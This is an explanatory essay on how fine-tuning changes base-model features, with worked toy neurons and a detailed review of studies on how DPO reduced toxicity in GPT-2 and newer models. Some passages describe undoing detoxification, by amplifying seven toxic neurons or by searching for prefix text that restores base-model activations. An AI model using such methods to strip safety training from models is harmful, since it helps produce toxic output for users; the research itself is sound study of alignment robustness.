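# Can base-model features that fine-tuning removed or bypassed explain how a chat model behaves?

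## What can fine-tuning do to a feature of the base model?

Developers make a chat model in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune the base model by training it further, on far less data, until it behaves as an assistant that answers users. The chat model has the same architecture as the base model and starts from its weights, yet the two behave very differently. Researchers can investigate what changed inside using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts.

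A base model contains features, which are internal parts that stand for a concept, such as profanity or legal language, and become active when that concept is relevant. Fine-tuning may delete some of these features, keep them from becoming active, or leave them unused by later parts of the model. These losses might explain some of the chat model's behavior. Two rival explanations are that the chat model uses the base model's features in new contexts, and that it contains features the base model never had.

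### From base model to chat model

A base model continues whatever text it receives. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) demonstrates this with a small Ministral base model, which continues the text of an instruction, whereas an instruction-tuned model would follow it. Given a question, a base model may well write another question, since lists of questions are common on the web.

In supervised fine-tuning, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes it, developers show the model instructions paired with good responses and train it to reproduce those responses. Preference training usually follows, using pairs of answers in which people preferred one. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program checks the outcome, for instance whether a mathematical answer matches the known answer. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference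 optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of current fine-tuning recipes.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and measures both against a frozen reference copy of the model. They derived it from an older objective for learning from human feedback:

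$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty, in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model could drift to answers on which the reward is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. DPO drops the separate reward model but keeps the penalty, which, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, enters implicitly through the reference model.

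The reference model for the KL penalty is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty keeps the final model close to the base model only if developers skipped that stage. The penalty applies to output probabilities and doesn't directly constrain individual weights or activations. A model can therefore satisfy it whether training removed a feature or left the feature intact but never activated. The training objective doesn't show which happened, so researchers have to compare the internals of the base and final models.

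Researchers can compare a base model with its fine-tuned version only where developers have released both. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, has no released base model, while the Olmo 3 family, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, comes with its base models and intermediate stages. Such releases let researchers identify the stage of training at which a change occurred. *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, follows three lines of post-training from one 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model, including one that applies reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning.

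### Reading and writing in the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, and the running total is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer $i$ as

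$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

with $a^{(i)}$ for the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ for the MLP output. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its weights, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output. Since layers can only add, a later layer that has to get rid of an earlier layer's contribution must write its opposite.

The MLP breaks down further, into neurons. Each neuron has two weight vectors, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The key decides when the neuron fires, and the value is what the neuron then writes. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, set out the whole layer as a sum:

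$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the stream $x$ points the same way as the key. The activation function $\sigma$ converts this dot product into the neuron's activation. The simplest version, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The neuron then adds its value vector, scaled by the activation, to the stream. GPT-2 medium, which Lee and colleagues studied, has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, so its neurons make about 98,000 of these small additions for every token.

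We can often interpret a value vector by taking its dot product with a token's embedding (the vector that represents the token), which shows whether the neuron makes that token more or less likely to come next. For example, a neuron whose value vector points in a similar direction to the embeddings of insults makes insults more likely whenever its key matches the input.

Newer models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron applies two weight vectors to the residual stream and multiplies the results to get its activation. The activation can therefore be negative, in which case the neuron writes its value vector with the sign reversed. One neuron can thus serve two functions, one for each sign. The key-value description still applies, but each key consists of two vectors.

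### What counts as a feature

To say that fine-tuning removed a feature, one has to know what a feature is, and on this the field is split. The oldest candidate is the single neuron. Another is a direction in the residual stream, which many neurons may write together. The candidate that has dominated since 2023 is the latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The SAE first computes

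$$f = g\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $g$ is a function such as ReLU, and $f$ is a much longer list of latent activations, most of them zero for any given token. It then rebuilds $x$ by adding up one direction for each active latent. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues used SAEs with eight times as many latents as the activation vector has entries.

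The argument for SAEs began with a problem with neurons. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons has to represent several concepts in each neuron. A tool such as an SAE would then have to separate them.

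In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argued that most apparent mixtures are one concept with related offshoots, and estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (each neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function. Cammarata acknowledges how much that figure depends on thresholds, especially on how many weak activations are counted. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70% in a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. The model itself did not change, so the rise must come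 from the tools and the criterion.

Anthropic's later work also moved toward neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also in text about who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but its output is the same in both cases. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

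Experiments that switch neurons off support the same side. Arora and colleagues found that roughly 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, which is about as few as the number of SAE latents needed. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output, where the layer's value vectors have already been added together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues deleted the weakest 92.2% of MLP neuron activations in each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

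Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and does not much change the overall picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete account. Another view is that neurons and single directions are both too simple. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* gives an example in which a model represents a position along a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line between two points on the curve takes them through regions where the model's output turns to garbage.

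Whether fine-tuning removed a feature can depend on whether "feature" means a neuron, a direction or an SAE latent. Suppose that ten neurons in the base model each add 1 to the activation along the same direction, and that fine-tuning sets the value vectors of nine of them to zero. If features are neurons, nine are gone and one is intact. If features are directions, a single feature has dropped to a tenth of its strength. If features are SAE latents, and the latent for this direction needs a signal above 2 to become active, it goes from clearly active to zero and the feature has vanished. All three descriptions are correct, so saying that a feature "disappeared" means little without specifying which definition is used.

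Neurons are easier to compare between the base and chat models than SAE latents are. Each neuron in the chat model has an obvious counterpart at the same position in the same layer of the base model, so researchers can compare their weights directly. SAE latents come from a separate training run and reproduce the activations imperfectly, so a latent may seem to be missing from one model only because of a flaw in the SAE. Researchers have tried to address this problem with crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on both models at once.

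### Five fates, worked on one neuron

Suppose a ReLU neuron in the base model has a key vector $k$ of length 1. On a certain prompt, the residual stream $x$ gives $x \cdot k = 2$, so the neuron's activation is 2 and it writes $2v$ to the stream. In a later layer, a weight vector $u$ with $u \cdot v = 1$ reads a value of 2 from this direction. If any value above 1 makes the model answer a question with another question, the base model will do so on this prompt. Suppose the chat model does not. Fine-tuning could have caused this difference in several ways.

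When the feature is **bypassed**, earlier layers of the chat model shift the stream by $-3$ along the key. The match becomes $2 - 3 = -1$, ReLU turns it into 0, and the neuron adds nothing to the stream. Its key and value are unchanged. If a researcher forces the activation back to 2, the neuron adds $2v$, the later layer receives 2, and the old behaviour returns. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO did this to the features behind toxic text in GPT-2 medium.

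Fine-tuning can **remove** the feature by setting $v$ to 0. The key still matches and the activation is still 2, but the neuron writes $2 \times 0 = 0$. Forcing the activation to 2 therefore changes nothing. To restore the behaviour, the researcher has to add the vector $2v$ from the base model to the chat model's stream. Fine-tuning could also remove the feature by setting the key to 0. Forcing the activation to 2 would then restore the behaviour, as it does for a bypassed neuron, so the researcher can only tell these two cases apart by inspecting the weights.

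**Unread.** The neuron still fires and writes $2v$ as before, but fine-tuning has changed the later weight so that $u \cdot v = 0$. The two models agree along $v$, so there is nothing to restore in the stream. Writing more of $v$ would not help either, because any multiple of $v$ still has a zero dot product with $u$. Only restoring the old $u$ in the chat model revives the behaviour. *Represented but misread* argues that post-training makes a change at this stage, altering how models read out what they represent.

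A neuron is **repurposed** when it, its value vector and its readers all remain, but the chat model activates it on different prompts. For example, if the match on a prompt is $-1$ in the base model and 2 in the chat model, the neuron is inactive in the base model but writes $2v$ in the chat model. Restoring the base model's activation on this prompt turns the neuron off, which removes a new behaviour of the chat model.

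Fine-tuning can create a **new feature**, a direction $w$ in the chat model that has no counterpart in the base model. There is then no old activation to restore, but a researcher can delete $w$ from the chat model and see which behaviour disappears. Adding $w$ to the base model is a weaker test, since the base model may have no weights that read it.

| Fate | What fine-tuning changed | Written on the old prompt | Force the activation to its base value | Put the base model's $2v$ into the stream |
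|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed | the stream that reaches the key | 0 | old behaviour returns | old behaviour returns |
| Removed (value set to 0) | the neuron's own weights | 0 | no effect | old behaviour returns |
| Unread | the later weight $u$ | $2v$ | no effect | no effect |
| Repurposed | the prompts that trigger the neuron | $2v$, if it still fires there | on a new prompt, the new behaviour goes | no effect where it still fires |
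| New | a direction $w$ appears | no $v$ to compare | no base value exists | no base vector exists |

People sometimes describe a lost feature as "disconnected from the residual stream". The phrase fits three of these outcomes, which need different repairs. A bypassed neuron is no longer activated by the stream. A removed neuron has a value vector of zero, so it writes nothing to the stream even when it activates. An unread feature is still in the stream at full strength, but nothing downstream reads it anymore. A test that only forces activations will find the bypassed neuron and miss the other two.

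Real cases are messier than the toy example. A neuron can stop firing on its old prompts and start firing on new ones, so it is both bypassed and repurposed. Fine-tuning can also halve a value vector or rotate it slightly without deleting it. Another way to repair a bypass is to add $3k$ back to the stream. This would make the neuron fire again, but it would also disturb every other neuron whose key overlaps with $k$, so it would be harder to attribute a change in behaviour to this neuron.

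### Ablation, patching, steering and the recovered fraction

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation as their standard method because setting an activation to 0 may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. The two methods are nearly equivalent for a neuron that is active on one token in a hundred. Ablating a bypassed or removed neuron in the chat model has no effect, because the neuron already contributes nothing there. It can instead be ablated in the base model, to see whether that model then behaves more like the chat model.

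Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer.

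In cross-model patching, a researcher runs the base model and the chat model on the same prompt, then copies an activation from one into the other. This avoids having to choose how to corrupt the prompt, which can strongly affect the results. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found peak effects two to five times higher when they corrupted the prompt with random noise than when they swapped in a similar name. However, the receiving layers don't normally process the other model's activations, so part of any effect may come from the mismatch.

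Steering raises or lowers a feature directly by adding a chosen direction to the activations or subtracting it. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, described in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, boosting a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude mention the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant. An MLP neuron works similarly, adding its activation times one fixed vector, so Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat each neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

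These interventions need a common scale. Let $m$ be some measure of the behaviour, and let the gap between the two models be $m_{base} - m_{chat}$. When a researcher restores something from the base model in the chat model and measures $m_{restored}$, the recovered fraction is

$$R = \frac{m_{restored} - m_{chat}}{m_{base} - m_{chat}}$$

A value of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and 1 means the chat model now behaves like the base model on this measure. Zhang and Nanda use the same formula within a single model, with the clean run in place of the base model and the corrupted run in place of the chat model. They recommend the logit difference as the measure $m$, which is the logit of one possible answer minus that of another. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the logit of a swear word minus that of a neutral word is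 4 in the base model, −1 in the chat model, and 1.5 in the chat model after a feature is restored. The recovered fraction is $(1.5 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.5$.

The fraction falls below 0 when the intervention pushes the chat model further from the base model, and exceeds 1 when the intervention moves it past the base model. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities partly because probabilities can hide components that work against the behaviour. $R$ applies only to one measure on one set of prompts, so an intervention may recover all of a difference in swearing and none of a difference in politeness.

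### When an absence explains a behaviour

Fine-tuning changes many things at once, and most of them may have no bearing on a given behaviour. The loss of a base-model feature explains a behaviour only if restoring the feature would change that behaviour, so a list of lost features is only a list of possible explanations. For example, a chat model might have lost a feature for old forum signatures and also learned to refuse dangerous requests. If restoring the feature would not change the refusals, its loss does not explain them.

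A fair test of restoring a feature adds it back at the strength it had in the base model on the same prompt. A strong enough profanity vector will make almost any model swear, including one that never lost the feature, which shows only that later layers still respond to that direction. A random vector of the same length is a useful control, since a large push in any direction can disrupt a trained habit. If losing a feature is enough to produce the chat model's behaviour, ablating that feature in the base model should shift its behaviour toward the chat model's. If it doesn't, the behaviour also depends on something else that fine-tuning changed.

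Restoring a feature can also fail to bring back a behaviour that the feature helped produce in the base model. Suppose three neurons each write $2v$ in the base model, the later layer needs more than $5v$ to produce the behaviour, and fine-tuning has bypassed all three. Restoring any one of them gives only $2v$, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that none of them matters. Restoring all three gives $6v$, and the behaviour comes back. Real models have this kind of redundancy. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and Zhang and Nanda found that patching several adjacent layers together had larger effects than patching them one at a time and adding up the results. If a concept lies on a curve, as in Goodfire's example, restoring it along a straight line may also fail because it puts the model in a state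 it cannot use.

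## Did preference training remove toxicity from GPT-2 or route around it?

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning can bypass a feature comes from GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 355 million parameters. In January 2024, Lee and colleagues trained it with DPO to write less toxic text. The neurons that promote insults and swear words were almost unchanged afterward but fired less, and making a few of them easier to trigger brought the toxic text back. Later work found that the reduced firing explains only a small part of the drop in toxicity.

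Lee and colleagues applied DPO directly to the base GPT-2, with no supervised stage, to make it less toxic. The result was not a chat model, and it is an easier case than a real assistant because there is only one behaviour to explain and one round of training that could have caused it.

### Finding the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues first looked for a direction in the residual stream that represents toxicity. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe takes the dot product of a learned vector with the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all the tokens of a comment. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

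They then compared the probe's vector with the value vector of every MLP neuron, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. They kept the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's. These promote different kinds of toxic text. One in layer 19 mostly promotes swear words, one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promotes sexual terms.

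To test whether value vectors that resemble the probe also affect what the model writes, Lee and colleagues gave the base model 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations. An automated scorer, Perspective API, rated the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1, and the base model averaged 0.453. Subtracting the layer-19 neuron's value vector from the stream at the last layer lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's vector lowered it to 0.245, so both directions affect the output.

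The DPO training used 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was generated by using the same probe to push the model's activations toward toxicity. After training, the toxicity score was 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.34. The model's most likely next word after "Holy" changed from a swear word to "cow".

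The same probe shaped the rejected texts and identified the toxic neurons, so training penalized roughly the kind of text those neurons promote. If anything, this should have favoured an explanation involving those neurons.

### How small weight changes moved the stream

DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter of the trained model, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart in the base model. DPO had therefore not removed these features in the sense used above. Yet the toxic neurons' average activations fell when the trained model continued the same 1,199 prompts.

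If a neuron's key stays the same and its activation falls, the stream that reaches it must have changed. Lee and colleagues measured this change as the difference between the two models' streams on the same prompt, just before the MLP of layer 19:

$$\delta = x_{DPO} - x_{base}$$

The match with a toxic neuron's key $k$ is then $k \cdot x_{DPO} = k \cdot x_{base} + k \cdot \delta$, so the neuron fires less whenever $k \cdot \delta$ is negative. The shift was similar across prompts, so they described it as an offset DPO had learned that moves the residual stream out of the region where toxic neurons fire.

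The source of the offset was less obvious. The value vectors of neurons in earlier layers had all changed slightly, but most of those changes pointed in the opposite direction to $\delta$, although one would expect them to point the same way.

Lee and colleagues traced the reversal to GPT-2's activation function, GELU. It resembles ReLU, but for negative inputs its output is slightly below zero, while ReLU's is exactly zero. At an input of −1 it gives about −0.16, and at −2 about −0.05. A neuron that looks inactive therefore still contributes a small negative multiple of its value vector. If its activation is $m$ and training changes its value vector by $\Delta v$, its contribution changes by $m\,\Delta v$, which points in the opposite direction to $\Delta v$ when $m$ is negative.

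The toy neuron in the previous section stopped firing when the stream shifted by $-3$ along its key $k$. If DPO adds $0.02k$ to the value vector of an earlier neuron whose activation is $-0.05$, the stream moves by $-0.05 \times 0.02k = -0.001k$, which is negligible. Three thousand such neurons together move it by $-3k$, and GPT-2 medium has nearly 78,000 MLP neurons before layer 19. When one of these neurons fires, its changed value vector moves the stream in the $+k$ direction instead, but most of them are inactive on any given token.

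Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty led training to make many tiny changes rather than a few large ones, because tiny changes disturb the model's other predictions less. They note that in earlier experiments by others, fine-tuning without such a penalty concentrated its changes in late layers. They did not test their explanation by training without the penalty.

### Seven neurons bring the toxicity back

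If the toxic neurons still work, triggering them should make the trained model toxic again. Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity probe and multiplied their key vectors by 10. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, compared with 0.453 for the base model, so the change reversed 102% of the reduction from training. Perplexity stayed at about 23.3, so the change didn't damage the model's ordinary predictions.

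This is good evidence that the seven value vectors still produce toxic text when their neurons fire. It counts against the possibility that preference training removed these features, or that whatever turns the residual stream into words stopped responding to them.

But multiplying a key by 10 does not undo the offset. Suppose a neuron's match was 2 in the base model and 0.5 after DPO. The longer key raises it to 5, more than twice its value before training. A match that had fallen to −1 becomes −10, and the neuron stays off. The simplified formula also leaves out a constant that GPT-2's neurons add to the match before applying GELU. If that constant is −1, a match of 0.5 gives −0.5 and the neuron is inactive. With the longer key, the sum is $5 - 1 = 4$ and the neuron fires strongly. Some of these neurons may therefore be much more active than they were in the base model.

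A different kind of attack also recovers the toxicity, without changing any weights. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, searched for text that, when placed before a prompt, makes a trained model's internal activations resemble those of the base model. The attack raised the toxicity of their own DPO version of GPT-2 medium from 0.224 to 0.660, above the base model's 0.513, so the ability clearly survives in that model. For Gemma-2B, the attack raised toxicity only from 0.244 to 0.269, compared with 0.486 for the base model. This result is harder to interpret, because the ability may be gone or the search may have failed to find text that triggers it.

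### What silencing the toxic neurons accounts for

Lee and colleagues had shown that the toxic neurons fired less after DPO and that amplifying seven of them restored the toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO reduced toxicity by silencing these neurons. They made the same change in the base model, which should become about as non-toxic as the trained one if the silencing explains the effect. The results below come from the paper's June 2025 revision, whose co-authors include Andrew Lee, first author of the earlier paper.

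They trained four base models on the same 24,576 pairs: GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In each they trained a toxicity probe and took the 256 neurons with the closest value vectors. They then ran the base model with those neurons' activations set to their average values after DPO, taken over the 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens for each. They scored toxicity with a different classifier, Detoxify, so their numbers for GPT-2 differ from Lee's. The base model scored 0.545, the DPO model 0.210, and the base model with the 256 neurons patched 0.465. Here the intervention moves the base model toward the trained one, so the recovered fraction is

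$$R = \frac{0.545 - 0.465}{0.545 - 0.210} = \frac{0.080}{0.335} = 0.24$$

The same patch closed less of the gap in the other models than in GPT-2: 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, counting a neuron as toxic only if GPT-4o judged at least one of the ten tokens it promoted most to be toxic. In GPT-2, 59 neurons met this definition, and patching them closed 20% of the gap. In each of the other models, between 3 and 14 neurons met it, and patching them closed less than 2%.

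Setting a neuron to a fixed average also removes any strong firing, so the patch should suppress these neurons at least as much as DPO did. This makes the low fractions more convincing.

The share of the reduction that comes from toxic neurons depends on how it is measured, but it is below half on every measure here. In *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), Yang and colleagues added up how much each neuron's output had moved along the probe and attributed 31.8% of the reduction to toxic neurons. A second version of the paper, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (2024), put the share at 4.9%.

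Seven neurons can restore all of the toxicity, even though silencing 256 removes so little of it, because a large enough increase in their output can make up for what other neurons lost. Suppose toxic text depends on a total signal of 10 in the base model, of which toxic neurons contribute 2 and thousands of other neurons contribute 8. DPO halves both, to 1 and 4, leaving a total of 5. The toxic neurons account for 1 of the 5 units lost, or 20%. Multiplying their remaining output by six raises it to 6, which brings the total back to 10 when added to the 4 from the other neurons.

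Reactivation thus shows that a feature survives and can produce the behaviour. It doesn't show that training changed the behaviour by silencing that feature.

Even if the offset that Lee and colleagues found is real, it could reduce toxicity mostly by means other than turning off toxic neurons. A shift away from toxic words stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so it can lower those words' logits directly. This direct effect can be large. When Lee and colleagues subtracted the probe's vector at the base model's last layer, too late to silence neurons in earlier layers, toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245, about 85% of the reduction that DPO achieved.

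*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still gives the narrower account that DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place and adds offsets that bypass them. This is true, but the paper does not mention how little of DPO's effect depends on those vectors. Its own experiments fit the broader account. An approach based on RMU, a method for making models forget hazardous knowledge, worked poorly on toxicity, which the paper describes as spread across layers.

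### Small shifts across the whole network

Yang and colleagues looked for the rest of the effect in the other MLP neurons. They computed how much each neuron contributed along the toxicity probe's direction before and after DPO. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less in that direction after training, and the others contributed more. These opposing changes largely cancelled out, and the net change was DPO's effect on toxicity.

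A neuron can write less toxicity in several ways, because its value vector may point along the probe's toxic direction or against it, and its activation may be positive or negative. The activations below are invented, and each value vector has a dot product of 1 or −1 with the toxic direction. The last two columns give each group's actual share of the neurons that shifted toward writing less toxicity.

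| Value vector points | Activation, before → after DPO | Written in the toxic direction | Share in GPT-2 medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toward toxicity | 2 → 1.5 | 2 → 1.5 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| toward toxicity | −0.1 → −0.2 | −0.1 → −0.2 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| away from toxicity | 2 → 2.5 | −2 → −2.5 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| away from toxicity | −0.2 → −0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

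Lee's account covers only the top row. The bottom row holds half of the helpful neurons in GPT-2. Their value vectors point away from toxicity, but their activations are negative, which reverses the vectors, so each neuron adds a little toxicity. DPO moves these activations closer to zero, so the neurons add less.

GPT-2's shares are uneven because 87% of its MLP neurons have a negative average activation. In the three newer models, about 50% do, which matters for Lee's explanation of the offset. In GPT-2, training can shift most value vectors in the same direction, and their negative activations reverse the effect on the residual stream. In Llama, the same shift would push the residual stream one way through half of the neurons and the opposite way through the rest, so training would have to shift the two halves differently.

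Yang and colleagues then patched the groups into the base models one after another, again using average activations from the DPO models. Their toxicity scores give the following recovered fractions:

| Neurons set to their post-DPO averages | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most toxic neurons | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Toward toxicity, positive activation | 41.2% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 1.6% |
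| … plus away from toxicity, negative activation | 98.2% | 12.2% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| … plus toward toxicity, negative activation | 104.8% | 41.2% | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| All four groups | 121.2% | 85.5% | 93.8% | 116.8% |

Two of the models end up less toxic than DPO made them. This is unsurprising because the four groups contain only neurons whose change reduced toxicity. The patch leaves out the 42% to 48% of neurons whose change increased it, so it can easily reduce toxicity more than DPO did. When Yang and colleagues patched in only the changes that increased toxicity, it rose in all four models. In GPT-2 it reached 0.853, although that model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

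The four groups cover every combination of two signs, so any neuron that moved the helpful way has to fall into one of them. They aren't separate mechanisms that the researchers discovered, either. The patch does show that changes in MLP activations are enough to reproduce most or all of DPO's effect. It could have failed if, for instance, DPO had worked mainly by changing the attention layers' outputs. In Llama, patching even this favourable selection of neurons left about 15% of the gap open.

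The fractions also can't be read as independent contributions, because neurons in different layers affect one another. In Llama, the first two groups together close 12% of the gap, while the last one adds 44 percentage points once the others are in place. A different order would have given each group a different share. In Mistral, patching about 70,000 neurons of the first group closed 1.6% of the gap, far less than the 16.5% from patching the 256 most toxic neurons. The Mistral numbers are also less certain than the others, because Yang and colleagues give Mistral's DPO score as 0.191 in their main results and 0.221 in an appendix. Using 0.221 would raise the last entry in the table to 129%.

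In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues sorted neurons only by their value vectors and their activations in the base model, not by how DPO had changed them. They then shifted the activations of 55% of these neurons by 1% each, always in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.203, compared with 0.210 for DPO, and Llama's to 0.241, the same as DPO's. Gemma and Mistral became less toxic than their DPO versions. The edited models did slightly worse on a test of how closely their continuations matched real Wikipedia text. Small coordinated shifts across about half the neurons can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, without singling out the most toxic neurons.

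DPO's own shifts were much less coordinated. Across all neurons, the correlation between how far a neuron's activation moved and how closely its value vector matched the probe was 0.004 or less in every model, and Yang and colleagues call the shifts largely random. Sepahvand and colleagues found more of a pattern when they looked only at the size of each change. After DPO, the neurons most aligned with toxicity and those most opposed to it had changed more than neutral ones. A correlation over the whole network could easily miss this, because it measures only straight-line trends and the extreme neurons are few. The most toxic neurons may well have changed more than others while contributing little to the total.

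These results all depend on treating toxicity as one direction. When Yang and colleagues split it into three directions in GPT-2, roughly for strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms, 74.7% of value vectors pointed toward toxicity on at least one and away from it on another. Which neurons count as toxic also depends on how researchers look for them. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) searched five small models for the layers that differ most between toxic and neutral text. They found the strongest signals in the first few MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but in layers 19 to 23 of Llama-3.2-3B. A neuron that detects toxic input does not necessarily promote toxic output, so their layers and Yang's neurons may be different parts of the network.

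### Whether one offset explains the change

If DPO mainly adds an offset to the residual stream, subtracting that offset should restore the old behaviour, whichever neurons it affects. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO adds nearly the same vector to the stream on every prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on general data about helpfulness and harmlessness, then averaged the difference between its final-layer stream and the base model's. The shifts on individual prompts pointed in almost the same direction as this average, with most cosine similarities well above 0.9. Subtracting the average from the trained model's stream nearly restored the base model's behaviour.

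They also offer a mathematical reason. For a single next token, the difference in log-probability between a preferred token $y^+$ and a rejected token $y^-$ is

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = h(x) \cdot (e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$$

where $h(x)$ is the final stream and $e_y$ is the vector that the model uses to compute token $y$'s logit. The quickest way to increase this difference is to move $h(x)$ along $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$. As *MetaSteer* (2026) points out, though, this direction changes with the pair of tokens, so the formula alone doesn't imply one direction for all prompts. Moving from a swear word to "cow" and from "Sure" to "Sorry" could require quite different shifts. Any common direction has to be found by measurement.

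Raina's measurements support a shift shared by nearly all prompts, at least for that model and data, but they reveal little about how DPO produced it. The model computes its output directly from the final stream, so if nearly every prompt has the same shift there, subtracting it nearly restores the base model's final stream, and with it the base model's output. This would work whether DPO had silenced a few toxic neurons or slightly changed every neuron in the network.

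Sepahvand and colleagues ran a more demanding test on models trained specifically against toxicity. They computed the average difference between the base and DPO models' residual streams on toxic text at every layer, then deleted that direction from the DPO model's residual stream as it generated text. In GPT-2 medium, toxicity rose from 0.224 to 0.315, 31% of the way back to the base model's 0.513. In Gemma-2B, it rose from 0.244 to 0.248, 2% of the way back to its base model's level.

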